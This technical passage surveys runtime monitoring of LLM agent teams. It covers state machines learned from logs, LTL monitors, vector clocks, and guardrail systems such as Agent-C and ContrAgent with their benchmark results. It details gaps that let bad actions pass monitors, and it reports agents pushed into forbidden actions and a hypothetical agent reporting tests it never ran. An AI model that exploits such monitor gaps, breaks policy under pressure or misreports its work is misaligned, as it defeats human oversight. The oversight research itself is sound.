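In the loop between search and edit, for example, no strategy can learn the right limit for every agent that has one and also recognize an agent that has none. Suppose that the logs contain runs with one, two and three rounds of editing. They fit both an agent with a limit of three and an agent that can edit any number of times. If the learner assumes there is no limit when there is one, no future run will contradict it. If it assumes the lowest limit that fits the data, it will eventually be right about every agent with a limit, but for an agent without one it will have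 to keep raising its guess forever.

If the code-review team's log shows no untested merges, a coded gate may make such merges impossible, or the Committer may just not have tried one yet. Reading the gate's code can show which is the case, since more logs of the same kind would still fit both explanations.

A learner can avoid Gold's result by considering a smaller class of machines. Merging by last activity does this by assuming that the last activity alone determines what can come next. Under that assumption, enough runs identify the machine, and the sample bound gives the number needed. If the assumption is wrong, the method still produces a machine that replays the data well, but that machine describes a different system from the one that produced the runs. Cho and colleagues therefore claim to recover only the directly-follows relation in the logs, not the process that generated them.

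A "positive" example can also be a failed run. In the SWE-agent data, a machine built from successful runs alone had 9 states, while one built from failed runs had all 25. An engineer who wants a model of acceptable behaviour could therefore learn it only from runs that someone has approved. On tau2-bench, though, machines built from successful and failed runs had the same structure and differed only in how often each transition occurred. Across the labelled datasets, replay fitness by itself was no better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones. Cho and colleagues use further features, such as error rates and how surprising each step is, to predict failure and stop runs early.

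### A bad merge that the learned machine accepts

Suppose that the code-review team's log consists of many copies of two good runs, which differ only in which reviewer finishes first:

- patch, tests pass, scan clears, propose, merge;
- patch, scan clears, tests pass, propose, merge.

The learned machine has five activities and six states. Now the Orchestrator proposes a patch that nobody has tested:

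- patch, scan clears, propose, merge.

The machine accepts this run because every pair of consecutive activities in it also occurs in a good run. "Patch" leads to "scan clears" in the second good run, "scan clears" leads to "propose" in the first, and "propose" leads to "merge" in both. Replay fitness is therefore 1.000. The machine's state records only the last activity, so after the proposal it is "propose" whether or not the tests have passed since the last change.

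The hand-written monitor for the two reviews needs only five states. The learned machine has six, but it stores neither a valid test result nor a valid scan result.

A learned model can predict the next activity well and still have this gap. In the SWE-agent data, the uncertainty about the next activity is 2.16 bits without any context, 1.06 bits given the last activity and 0.80 bits given the last two, so most of the reduction comes from the last activity alone. The merge rule may depend on something that happened fifty steps earlier, and it matters at only one step in the run, so it has almost no effect on average prediction accuracy.

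Alergia can do better here. In the good runs, a clearance straight after the patch is always followed by a test result, while a clearance after the tests is always followed by a proposal. Given enough runs, Alergia's statistical test detects this difference, and the algorithm keeps two "scan clears" states. The one straight after the patch has no transition to "propose", so the bad run doesn't fit the model.

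*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses Alergia because it can infer hidden states from differences in later behaviour, without assuming that each recorded symbol contains everything relevant. It also reduces the manual work of choosing symbols by having a language model propose categories for the actions and their results, merge similar categories, and assign every step to one of them. As with any such labelling, this can introduce errors.

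Alergia keeps two states separate only if the agents behaved differently after reaching them in past runs. If the team had often skipped the tests and then carried on exactly as after a pass, Alergia would combine the two histories into one state, and untested merges would become a normal part of the model. The merge rule separates those histories because of what people require of the team, which no amount of data about the team's habits contains.

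### When several agents share one log

The machine accepted the bad run because two agents had worked at the same time. If the tests had always finished before the scan, "patch" would never have led directly to "scan clears", and the machine would have rejected the run. In a log that combines several agents, two neighbouring events may be unrelated, but the merge by last activity treats each neighbouring pair as a transition of the system.

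The number of possible event orders grows quickly. Two agents with five events each can produce 252 different sequences, even if each agent always performs its own events in the same order. A third such agent raises the number to 756,756. A prefix tree needs a separate branch for each order that occurs. The merged machine stays small because it has one state per activity, regardless of the order.

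It pays for this by losing the order of events within each agent. Suppose the log now also records when each review starts, and that it contains all six possible orders of "start tests", "tests pass", "start scan" and "scan clears". In some runs the scan starts directly after the patch arrives, and in others a test result comes directly after the start of the scan. The machine therefore accepts this run:

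- patch, start scan, tests pass, scan clears, propose, merge.

If the tests passed without having started, the TestRunner's hand-written machine would enter its error state, and a prefix tree built from the same log would also reject the event.

Cho and colleagues swapped neighbouring events in 10% of positions and measured fitness again. It fell to 0.892 for the coding dataset SWE-smith and to 0.938 for SWE-agent, but it stayed at 1.000 for the multi-agent runs of Who_and_When and was almost as high, 0.999, for a single-agent dataset of web navigation. The swapped events in Who_and_When may have been independent, in which case the machine was right to accept both orders, or the machine may have become too permissive to reject a wrong order. The score doesn't show which. Since all runs in Who_and_When failed, its perfect replay score shows only that new failures resemble old ones.

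One remedy is to split the log by agent and learn a separate machine for each. In the TestRunner's own log, "tests pass" always follows "start tests", so a pass without a start is an unknown transition. Separate machines also avoid the state explosion of a single machine for the whole team.

Splitting the log doesn't fix the problem with the merge rule, because the Committer's own log includes the reviewers' reports, which can still arrive in either order. The machine learned from that log still accepts a proposal with only one report.

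The engineer can close the gap by putting the missing memory into the symbols, so that the log records each proposal as either "proposal with both results valid" or "proposal with a result missing". If all recorded merges followed the rule, only the first symbol leads to "merge" in the learned machine, so even the simple machine will flag an untested merge. But the program that chooses between the two symbols must remember the results and compare the versions, which is all the monitor has to do for this rule. Learned machines are more useful for catching departures from past runs that nobody thought to write a rule about, such as a TestRunner that reports a pass for tests it never started.

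## Turning an objective into a monitor

An engineer can work out by hand that a monitor for the merge rule needs one bit for the tests and another for the scan. With longer rules, or dozens of them, it is easy to forget a case. The engineer can instead write each rule as a formula in temporal logic and have a program generate the monitor from it.

### Operators for the order of events

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, describes a single trace. Its simplest formulas, such as "this event is a merge", describe one step. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) build larger formulas from these, and temporal operators refer to other steps. Every formula is true or false at each step i of a trace.

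| Operator | True at step i if | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| always, G φ | φ holds at step i and at every later step | Every merge command names a version. | G (merge → names a version) |
| eventually, F φ | φ holds at step i or at some later step | The Committer eventually answers. | F answer |
| until, φ U ψ | ψ holds at step i or later, and φ holds at every step from i until then | The Committer does not merge until a proposal arrives. | ¬merge U proposal |
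| previous, Y φ | step i − 1 exists and φ holds there | A merge comes directly after a proposal. | merge → Y proposal |
| since, φ S ψ | ψ held at step i or earlier, and φ has held at every step after that, up to i | The patch has not changed since the tests passed. | ¬change S pass |

Rules for agents mostly look backwards, because they permit an action only after something else has happened. The part of the merge rule that concerns the tests, "never merge unless the tests have passed since the last change", becomes

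G (merge → (¬(change ∨ fail) S pass)).

The inner part is true if a pass has occurred with no change or failure since. The outer part requires this at every merge. The formula treats the run as a single sequence of events, so when agents work in parallel, an engineer must also decide which agents' histories to count.

### A monitor with three states

The monitor for this formula starts in the state "not cleared". Its other two states are "cleared", when there is a valid pass, and "violated".

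| State | change | pass | fail | merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not cleared | not cleared | cleared | not cleared | violated |
| cleared | not cleared | cleared | not cleared | cleared |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

Suppose that someone changes the patch after it has passed, and the Committer merges it anyway:

| Step | Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
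| 1 | change | not cleared | not yet decided |
| 2 | pass | cleared | not yet decided |
| 3 | change | not cleared | not yet decided |
| 4 | merge | violated | violated |

A monitor that checked only whether the tests had ever passed would accept step 4.

A *Moore machine* is a state machine that assigns an output to each state. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) writes λ for the function that maps each state to its output. Here λ maps the state "violated" to the verdict "violated" and the other two states to "not yet decided".

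### Verdicts before the run ends

The standard definition of LTL concerns infinite traces, but a monitor only has the events so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore define the verdict on a finite trace u by considering every infinite trace that begins with u:

- if all of these traces satisfy the formula, the verdict is "satisfied";
- if none of them does, the verdict is "violated";
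- otherwise, the verdict is "not yet decided".

They argue that having only two verdicts, "satisfied" and "violated", would be misleading. For example, a rule might say that the Committer does not merge until a proposal arrives. Before a merge or a proposal happens, "satisfied" would hide that a violation is still possible, and "violated" would be a false alarm. If the proposal arrives first, the rule is satisfied whatever happens later.

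The definition also determines when the monitor must report a violation. If no continuation of u can satisfy the formula, the same is true of every longer trace that begins with u, so the violation becomes certain at a first moment. A correct monitor reports it at that moment and never changes its verdict afterwards.

"Every continuation" includes continuations that the real system can't produce. A state machine of the system can be used to exclude these, and Bollig defines the monitor's verdicts relative to such a model. Suppose the repository permanently closes each patch after merging it. If the model includes this fact, one good merge satisfies the rule for that patch, because no second merge can follow; otherwise, the verdict would stay "not yet decided" forever. But if the model came from logs and lacks a rare transition, the monitor may report "satisfied" and then miss a violation.

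### From a formula to a state machine

Bauer and colleagues also give a four-step construction that works for any LTL formula φ. It uses *Büchi automata*, state machines that read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton may have several possible next states for the same event, and it accepts a trace if at least one path through its states visits an accepting state infinitely often.

1. Build one Büchi automaton for φ and another for its negation ¬φ.
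2. For each state of both automata, check whether the automaton would accept any trace at all if it started there. This is the emptiness check. It amounts to searching for a path from that state to an accepting state that lies on a loop. States without such a path are dead ends.
3. Make each automaton deterministic. The new machine's state is the set of all states that the old one could be in after the events so far.
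4. Run the two deterministic machines side by side, so that each state of the monitor is a pair of sets. If the set for φ contains only dead ends or is empty, no continuation can satisfy φ, and the verdict is "violated". If this is true of the set for ¬φ, no continuation can violate φ, and the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise, the verdict is "not yet decided".

For "¬merge U proposal", the automaton for φ has the states "waiting" and "proposed", and only "proposed" is accepting. The automaton for ¬φ has the states "waiting" and "merged first". Both are accepting, because a run with no proposal also violates the formula. When a proposal arrives first, the automaton for ¬φ has no next state, so the formula is satisfied. When a merge comes first, the automaton for φ has no next state, so the formula is violated. Until one of these happens, both automata stay in "waiting". The resulting monitor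 has three states.

The emptiness check is unnecessary in this example, but it matters when two requirements come into conflict during a run. Suppose that the Committer must eventually merge a patch, and that it must never merge after a critical issue:

F merge ∧ G (critical → G ¬merge).

If a critical issue appears before any merge, the objective can no longer be met, even though the Committer has done nothing wrong. The automaton for φ could keep reading events in a state that still requires a merge, which is now forbidden. The emptiness check finds that no continuation from that state can satisfy φ, so the monitor reports the violation as soon as the critical issue appears.

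In the worst case, a formula of length n produces a Büchi automaton with exponentially many states in n, and step 3 adds a second exponential, giving up to 2^(2^O(n)) states. Typical formulas produce far smaller monitors. When Bauer and colleagues applied the construction to a well-known collection of real specifications, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Standard minimisation then gives the smallest deterministic monitor for the formula.

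A large monitor takes time mainly when the program generates it. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) measured a roughly constant 0.001 milliseconds per event with a monitor of this kind, regardless of trace length.

### One stored bit per subformula

Formulas about the past allow a simpler method. Whether "φ S ψ" is true now depends only on the current event and on whether it was true one step earlier:

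The formula φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true at step i exactly when either ψ is true at step i, or both φ is true at step i and φ S ψ was true at step i − 1.

Similarly, "Y φ" is true at step i if φ was true at step i − 1. A monitor can therefore store one bit for each subformula instead of the trace, and update all the bits at every event, starting with the innermost subformula. Before the first event, every "since" is false.

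For the test rule, let c be the bit for ¬(change ∨ fail) S pass. In the run above, c is 0 after the first change, 1 after the pass and 0 after the second change. It's still 0 at the merge, so "merge → c" is false and the monitor reports a violation. The bit c makes the same distinction as "cleared" and "not cleared".

A formula with n subformulas has at most 2ⁿ combinations of bits, but the monitor computes only the current one, so the work per event grows in proportion to n. This avoids the double exponential only if the objective has the form "always" followed by a formula about the present and the past. A single bit can't store a version number, so checking the full merge rule still requires stored data.

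The engineer has to decide what happens after the first violation. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) separates attempts from completed effects. Suppose the Committer tries to merge an untested patch and the monitor blocks it. A monitor for "always" that counts attempts then stays in the "violated" state permanently. If the workflow blocks every action in that state, the Committer can't merge even after the tests pass. Ferrando's alternative is a recoverable gate that checks only whether the current action is allowed, given the relevant history. In the example, the gate evaluates "merge → c" at every merge attempt, while a separate audit log keeps a record of the blocked attempt.

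Resetting the monitor after each blocked action is not a safe substitute, because a reset could also delete approvals and revocations that later decisions depend on.

### Objectives that no finite run can settle

"Every request eventually gets an answer" is a natural requirement for a team that coordinates by messages. In LTL it is

G (request → F answer).

No finite trace can violate or permanently satisfy the objective that every request is eventually answered, because any missing answers could still arrive and a later request could go unanswered forever. The verdict is therefore "not yet decided" after every finite trace, and the general construction gives a monitor with one state after minimisation.

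A formula is *monitorable* after a given trace if some continuation of that trace leads to a final verdict. Two large classes of formulas are always monitorable. In a *safety* property, every violation becomes certain at some finite point, as with a bad merge. In a *co-safety* property, every satisfaction becomes certain at some finite point, as with "the Committer eventually answers the first proposal". Bauer and colleagues show that some formulas in neither class are also monitorable, such as "the Committer eventually answers, and it never merges an untested patch". This formula is monitorable because a bad merge can always violate it, but a run without a bad merge never gets a final verdict.

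Some systems make use of the fact that agent sessions end. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write objectives in a version of LTL for finite traces. An unanswered request stays pending during the session. Just before the session ends, their software reports the open obligations to the agent, and any that remain open count as violations. This works for a customer-service conversation, but a code-review team that runs for weeks needs an earlier alarm.

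A deadline makes the violation detectable during the run. Suppose that an answer must arrive within k steps of the request. LTL can express this with the operator X (next), the future counterpart of "previous":

G (request → (X answer ∨ XX answer ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ answer)).

The monitor needs a counter. A request sets it to k, and each later event other than an answer lowers it by one. An answer stops the counter. If the counter reaches 0, the rule is violated. This gives k + 2 states: one for no open request, one for each counter value from k down to 1, and "violated". With k = 3, the trace "request, start tests, pass, answer" meets the deadline, but one more event before the answer would violate the rule.

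If one answer settles all open requests, a new request doesn't need to restart the counter, because an answer in time for the oldest request is also in time for the others. If each version of the patch needs its own answer, the monitor needs a counter for each open request.

A deadline measured in steps depends on what counts as a step. In the code-review team, a TestRunner that records every test separately could use up the Committer's deadline within a second. Filtering has the opposite effect. Ferrando's example rule requires an approval within the last six observations, so discarding some observations makes an old approval look recent.

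*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake. One tool call often makes several facts true at once. If the log records each fact as a separate step, the time windows in the rules drift without any error message.

Another problem is that a crashed team produces no events, so the counter stops. The engineer can add a clock that sends a regular "tick" event, or specify the deadline in real time. Bauer and colleagues extend their construction to a timed version of LTL, though the monitors are more complicated.

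### What current systems can express and when they act

Recent systems for language-model agents differ in how much of this logic they offer. *AgentSpec* (2025) is a language for writing rules, each with a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. Its example rule requires the user to confirm a financial transaction above a set amount. The merge rule fits this form if its condition can be checked against a record of earlier test results, since the merge command doesn't contain them.

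Developers of competing systems describe AgentSpec's limits differently. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, say that AgentSpec checks the actions taken so far but cannot refer to data inside the tools. Kekatos and colleagues group it with systems that check each call separately and so miss violations spread over several calls.

#### Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues' own system, Agent-C, has predicates for the order of tool calls. "Before" requires an earlier call, "After" requires a later one, and "Seq" requires two calls in a given order. The rules can compare the arguments of different calls, use the outputs of earlier calls and look up data in the tools. For the code-review team, a "Before" rule could require that an earlier test run passed on the same version as the merge. Merging a patch that changed after the test would break this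 rule, because the version numbers would differ. Alone, the rule would still accept "pass, fail, merge", because a pass did occur earlier. A further check could look up the latest test result for that version.

To check a proposed tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values that make formulas true, then checks whether all the formulas can be true at once. If they can, Agent-C allows the call because at least one continuation of the trace still satisfies the rules, as with the verdict "not yet decided".

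Agent-C checks the call while the language model is generating it. With open-weight models, Agent-C can discard the tokens of a forbidden call and sample a different call in their place. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again. If it finds no permitted call after a set number of attempts, it records an error for the model to read.

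Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy. *Utility* is the share in which it also completed the task correctly. These are the retail results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025:

| Safeguard | Conformance | Utility |
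|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard (a language model that judges each action) | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Agent-C should achieve full conformance by design, since it blocks any call that breaks the formal rules. The gain in utility is more informative, because it suggests that the agent often found a permitted way to finish the task. That gain did not extend to the airline tasks, where the same model reached 38.7% utility with AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules used in the comparison themselves. Across the ordinary tasks, Agent-C averaged 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 seconds without a safeguard.

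Stronger models also broke the rules. In 17 adversarial retail tasks, a simulated user pushed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do something forbidden. Without a safeguard, the model followed the policy in 23.5% of the tasks and carried out the harmful goal in 29.4%. With Agent-C, it followed the policy in all 17.

#### Symbolic contracts

ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' September 2026 system, is closer to classical runtime verification. Its rules use LTL on finite traces, with yes-or-no predicates about tool calls, results, permissions and counts. A contract consists of an *assumption* about the agent's environment and a *guarantee* that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. For the Committer, the assumption could be that every test report names the version it concerns, and the guarantee the merge rule. If a report arrives without a version, ContrAgent attributes the fault to the environment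 rather than to the Committer. This distinction would be useful in a team, but Xiao and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work.

Each assumption and each guarantee can be translated into a deterministic state machine. ContrAgent avoids building the whole machine by storing the part of the formula that the run still has to satisfy and rewriting it at every event. It reports a violation when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", which can happen later than the point at which the violation becomes certain. In the example of the critical issue, the remaining formula requires a merge and also forbids all merges, but ContrAgent would not yet report a violation if its simplifier missed this contradiction.

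ContrAgent checks a tool call before it executes. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a benchmark of operating procedures in seven customer-service domains. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
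| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, safety fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Success still fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor can't make the model more capable. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, and the paper includes no independent test of it.

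#### Several monitors instead of one logic

Ferrando argues against choosing a single formalism for all rules. His software, AgenticRV, collects events from different agent frameworks and gives each monitor only the information it needs. The monitors can use different logics or be ordinary programs. AgenticRV translates their verdicts into a common set and then decides whether to allow an agent's action. It can block an action only where it can delay the action until the monitors return their verdicts, and elsewhere it can only observe.

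He tested this on an incident-response workflow with two monitors. One, a temporal monitor, required a recent approval and a recent backup before any repair, and received a yes-or-no label for whether a report contained a secret. The other, an ordinary program, checked each report's destination and text. Fixed scripts, with no language model, made 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they blocked all six without blocking any safe ones.

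Ferrando built the unsafe requests so that each monitor would be needed. The result therefore shows that the combination can work, but not how often real agents need it. It also isn't strong evidence for using several logics. The temporal monitor missed the bad destination because nobody gave it that information, and a predicate such as "the destination is approved" would have been enough. The program also caught a secret that carried the wrong label, which supports using independent checks of the same fact, whatever the formalism.

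Kekatos and colleagues use separate monitors for location, time and the meaning of text, and combine the verdicts, because of a limit in the logic. Some rules depend on whether data can reach a forbidden place through a chain of connections of any length, while the agent is opening new connections. First-order temporal logic, which adds variables and quantifiers to the operators above, cannot express this in general. In the code-review team, an example would be a rule about whether a password in the patch could reach a public server through a series of mirrored repositories. In the paper's simulations of military and civil tasks, the full combination stopped every attack, while a substantial share succeeded against any one or two of the monitors.

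| System | What its rules can refer to | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | a trigger and conditions at that moment | when the trigger occurs |
| Agent-C | order of calls, arguments, earlier outputs and tool data, but not the directly preceding or following step | while the model generates a call |
| ContrAgent | LTL on finite traces, with permissions and counters | before a call, and at the end of the session |
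| AgenticRV | whatever the attached monitors support | before an action if it can hold the action back, otherwise afterwards |

The published tests of all four systems used single agents or scripted workflows. None of their rule languages can express objectives about probabilities, although AgenticRV could in principle attach a monitor that can.

### From a written policy to the right formula

All these systems need someone to translate a policy from ordinary language into rules. "Never merge unless the tests have passed since the last change" looks precise, but it doesn't cover a failure that follows a pass. Read literally, it gives

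G (merge → (¬change S pass)),

which allows the merge in "change, pass, fail, merge". The formula used earlier forbids it. The two monitors differ in one cell of the transition table, the one for "fail" in the state "cleared". A program can generate either monitor without error, and only the people who wrote the policy can decide between them.

"Until" causes similar trouble because "¬merge U proposal" also requires that a proposal eventually arrives, so a session that ends without one counts as a violation. If the policy is meant only to restrict merges, the formula needs the extra clause "or the Committer never merges". Xiao and colleagues include such a clause in their formula for refunds that require an earlier policy check.

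An error in the formula can also prevent the monitor from ever raising an alarm. If the formula refers to "merge" but the event appears in the log as "merge_patch", the condition before the arrow is never true, so the rule holds in every run. A monitor that has never raised an alarm may therefore have a formula that never applies.

Language models can write formulas, but a valid formula can have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the correct meaning. These figures may not apply to temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues also rate the certainty of most of their survey's main claims as very low.

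Kamath and colleagues report a better result with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which translated τ-bench's retail policy into Agent-C rules. An agent using these rules achieved the same conformance and utility as with the handwritten rules, though the generated rules contained some redundant checks. The test covered only one policy and one agent model, and the two sets of rules may still disagree on rare cases despite matching scores on ordinary tasks.

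In the translation method of Xiao and colleagues, a language model first writes a formula with placeholders, and a deterministic program then replaces the placeholders with predicates from a fixed list. The formula therefore can't refer to events that the log doesn't contain. The software also translates the formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. A separate check looks for conflicts between contracts, but a set of contracts without conflicts can still be incomplete.

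Omitted requirements were the larger problem in their data. When they replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs, the contracts caught 75.1%. Correcting every error in the most influential predicate, which records whether the main action succeeded, raised the share only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to requirements that no contract covered.

A single clause can also largely determine the results. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks correctly in all four attempts, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required that no attempt break a policy rule, the share fell to 0% in all three domains. Nearly all the violating runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the shares were 59%, 26% and 19%. The monitor was correct with or without the rule, but whether breaking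 it makes the agent unreliable depends on how much the rule matters to the company that wrote it.

If two people propose different formulas for the same policy, a program can run both automata side by side and search for the shortest trace on which their verdicts differ. For the two versions of the test rule, that trace is "pass, fail, merge". A reviewer who can't read temporal logic can still decide whether the Committer should be allowed to merge in that case.

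## Monitoring agents that run at the same time

The trace "pass, fail, merge" breaks the test rule when a single agent produces all three events. In the code-review team, the failure report may still be in transit when the Committer merges. A monitor that reads one log sorted by send time finds the failure before the merge and reports a violation, but the Committer applies the same rule to the messages it has received and finds a valid pass.

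The verdict from the log shows whether the team merged a patch after one of its agents had found a fault, while the one from Bollig's monitor shows whether the Committer followed the rule, given what it had received.

A single log can also show events in an order that never occurred. Suppose the clock on the TestRunner's machine runs three seconds fast. The TestRunner sends a pass at 10:00:05 but stamps it 10:00:08. The Committer receives the pass and merges at 10:00:07. When the log is sorted by timestamp, the merge comes before the pass, and the monitor raises a false alarm. Sorting by arrival at the log can cause the same error, because the record of the pass may arrive after the record of the merge. These errors disappear if all agents run on one machine and write to one log without delay. Even then, the log shows which messages the Committer had received when it merged only if it records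 the receipt of each message as well as the sending.

### One central monitor or one for each agent

In *Runtime Verification for Decentralized and Distributed Systems*, Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez distinguish two ways of monitoring processes that run in different places. In *orchestrated* monitoring, all processes make their events available to one central monitor. In *choreographed* monitoring, the monitors run where the events occur and exchange messages when a rule concerns several places.

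A central monitor is easier to write correctly than local monitors, because an engineer doesn't have to split the rule into parts that work together. But its communication grows with the number of processes and places, and the events it receives may contain private data. For the code-review team, these events could include source code and details of unfixed vulnerabilities, all of which an attacker could get from one machine. Local monitors usually send and expose less data, but they use computing time on the agents' own machines. If an outside company runs the Security agent, it may not allow this.

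Message delays affect a central monitor too. It can catch the failure in the example only if the TestRunner's record arrives before the merge. It can block the merge only if the Committer waits for its approval before every merge, so all merges stop if the monitor crashes.

Some local methods assume a shared clock. In one that Francalanza and colleagues describe, each monitor uses the events it has observed to simplify an ordinary LTL formula. If it can't reach a verdict, it sends the remaining formula to the other monitors. Without a shared clock, the monitors need another way to order events.

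### Causal order and vector clocks

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined such an order. Event a *happened before* event b if one of these conditions holds:

- both occurred at the same agent, and a came first;
- a is the sending of a message, and b is its receipt;
- a chain of such steps leads from a to b.

This is the *causal order*. Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. In the example, the agents send the failure report and decide to merge concurrently, regardless of the clock times. An event is *causally visible* to an agent if it happened at that agent or reached it through messages, possibly via other agents.

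Lamport also showed how to arrange all events in a single sequence that respects the causal order. Such a sequence has to put concurrent events in some order, so it can't tell a monitor whether the Committer knew about the failure. A *vector clock* can. Each agent stores one count for every agent in the team, giving the number of that agent's events in its own causal past. The counts start at zero and follow three rules:

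1. At each of its own events, an agent raises its own count by one.
2. When it sends a message, it attaches all its counts.
3. When it receives a message, it first takes the larger of the two counts for each agent, then applies rule 1.

The TestRunner's seventh event is visible to the Committer exactly when the Committer's count for the TestRunner is at least 7.

### A logic for what an agent can know

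Bollig adds such clocks to ZipperGen, a framework in which a programmer writes one workflow for the whole team and the software derives a program for each agent. Every branch in the workflow has an owner, and the owner evaluates a condition, called a *guard*, to choose what happens next. Causal Past Logic (CPL) is the language for these guards. It has the past-time operators "previous" and "since", which follow the history of a single agent, and two expressions that refer to other agents:

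- @A(φ) is true if the formula φ holds at the latest visible event of agent A.
- @A.x is the value of the variable x at that event.

The merge guard has four conditions, and all must be true. Here "passed" means "the status is passed", and the other status values are shortened the same way.

| Part of the guard | Meaning |
|---|---|
| @TestRunner.version = version | The latest visible test status concerns the proposed version. |
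| @Security.version = version | The latest visible scan status concerns the proposed version. |
| @TestRunner(¬(failed ∨ pending) S passed) | The tests have passed, with no visible failure or new candidate since. |
| @Security(¬(critical ∨ pending) S cleared) | The scan has cleared the patch, with no visible critical issue or new candidate since. |

The position of "since" determines which agent's history the formula follows. Inside the brackets, it follows the TestRunner's. Suppose the TestRunner reports a pass to the Committer, then fails a test, then starts another round and sends the Committer only the status "checking". The third part of the guard is false, because the TestRunner's history contains a failure after the pass. If "since" is outside the brackets, as in ¬@TestRunner(failed ∨ pending) S @TestRunner(passed), the formula follows the Committer's history instead. The Committer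 has received "passed" and then "checking", so this version is true and permits the merge.

If an agent has heard nothing from agent A, @A(φ) is false, like any comparison with a missing value. The merge guard therefore blocks the merge until the Committer has heard from both reviewers. A guard that requires only that no problem has been reported lacks this protection, because ¬@Security(critical) is true when the Committer has never heard from the Security agent.

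CPL adapts PT-DTL, a logic for distributed programs introduced in *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004). In both logics, each formula belongs to one process and describes what that process is aware of. In PT-DTL, every process knows the initial values of all the others, whereas in CPL those values are missing until a message arrives. Bollig also uses a formula's result to choose the next step of a workflow, while Sen and colleagues use it to check for violations.

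### The data that travels with each message

Each agent keeps a table with one row for every agent in the team. A row contains the count from the vector clock, the truth value of every subformula at that agent's latest visible event, and the variables that guards read from other agents. The merge guard has 16 subformulas and needs one such variable, the version. A full table for four agents therefore has four counts, 64 truth values and four version identifiers.

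At each event, the agent's monitor does the following:

1. If the event is the receipt of a message, it compares the counts in the message with its own. It copies the row of every agent for which the message has the higher count, and leaves the other rows alone.
2. It sets aside its own truth values from its previous event, which "previous" and "since" require.
3. It raises its own count and updates the agent's stored data.
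4. It evaluates all subformulas, starting with the innermost, and writes the results in its own row.
5. If the event is the sending of a message, it attaches the whole table.

A message that arrives late can't overwrite newer information. If the TestRunner reports a pass and then a failure, but the pass arrives second, the monitor keeps the row with the failure because the pass carries a lower count for the TestRunner. A merge rule based only on the reports' text and order of arrival would need a separate fix for this problem, such as sequence numbers.

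### The merge decision in clock values

The following run uses version 1 of the patch. O, T, S and C stand for the Orchestrator, TestRunner, Security agent and Committer, and T4 is the TestRunner's fourth event. The rows are in order of real time, except that the four Security events share one row. The run leaves out ZipperGen's own control messages.

| Event | What happens | Clock afterwards (O, T, S, C) |
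|---|---|---|
| O1 | Orchestrator sends version 1 to TestRunner | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| O2 | Orchestrator sends version 1 to Security | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| T1 | TestRunner receives it; status "pending" | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| T2 | Tests start; status "checking" | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| T3 | Required tests pass; status "passed" | (1, 3, 0, 0) |
| T4 | TestRunner sends the pass to Committer | (1, 4, 0, 0) |
| S1–S4 | Security receives version 1, scans it, clears it and reports to Committer | (2, 0, 4, 0) after S4 |
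| C1 | Committer receives the pass | (1, 4, 0, 1) |
| C2 | Committer receives the clearance | (2, 4, 4, 2) |
| T5 | Additional tests start; status "checking" | (1, 5, 0, 0) |
| T6 | A test fails; status "failed" | (1, 6, 0, 0) |
| T7 | TestRunner sends the failure to Committer | (1, 7, 0, 0) |
| O3 | Orchestrator proposes version 1 | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| C3 | Committer receives the proposal | (3, 4, 4, 3) |
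| C4 | Committer evaluates the guard | (3, 4, 4, 4) |
| C5 | Committer merges | (3, 4, 4, 5) |
| C6 | Committer receives the failure | (3, 7, 4, 6) |

At C2, the message from the Security agent has the counts (2, 0, 4, 0), and the Committer has (1, 4, 0, 1). The message has higher counts for the Orchestrator and the Security agent, so the monitor copies those two rows. It keeps its existing row for the TestRunner because the Security agent has received no messages from the TestRunner. The proposal at C3 has a higher count only for the Orchestrator.

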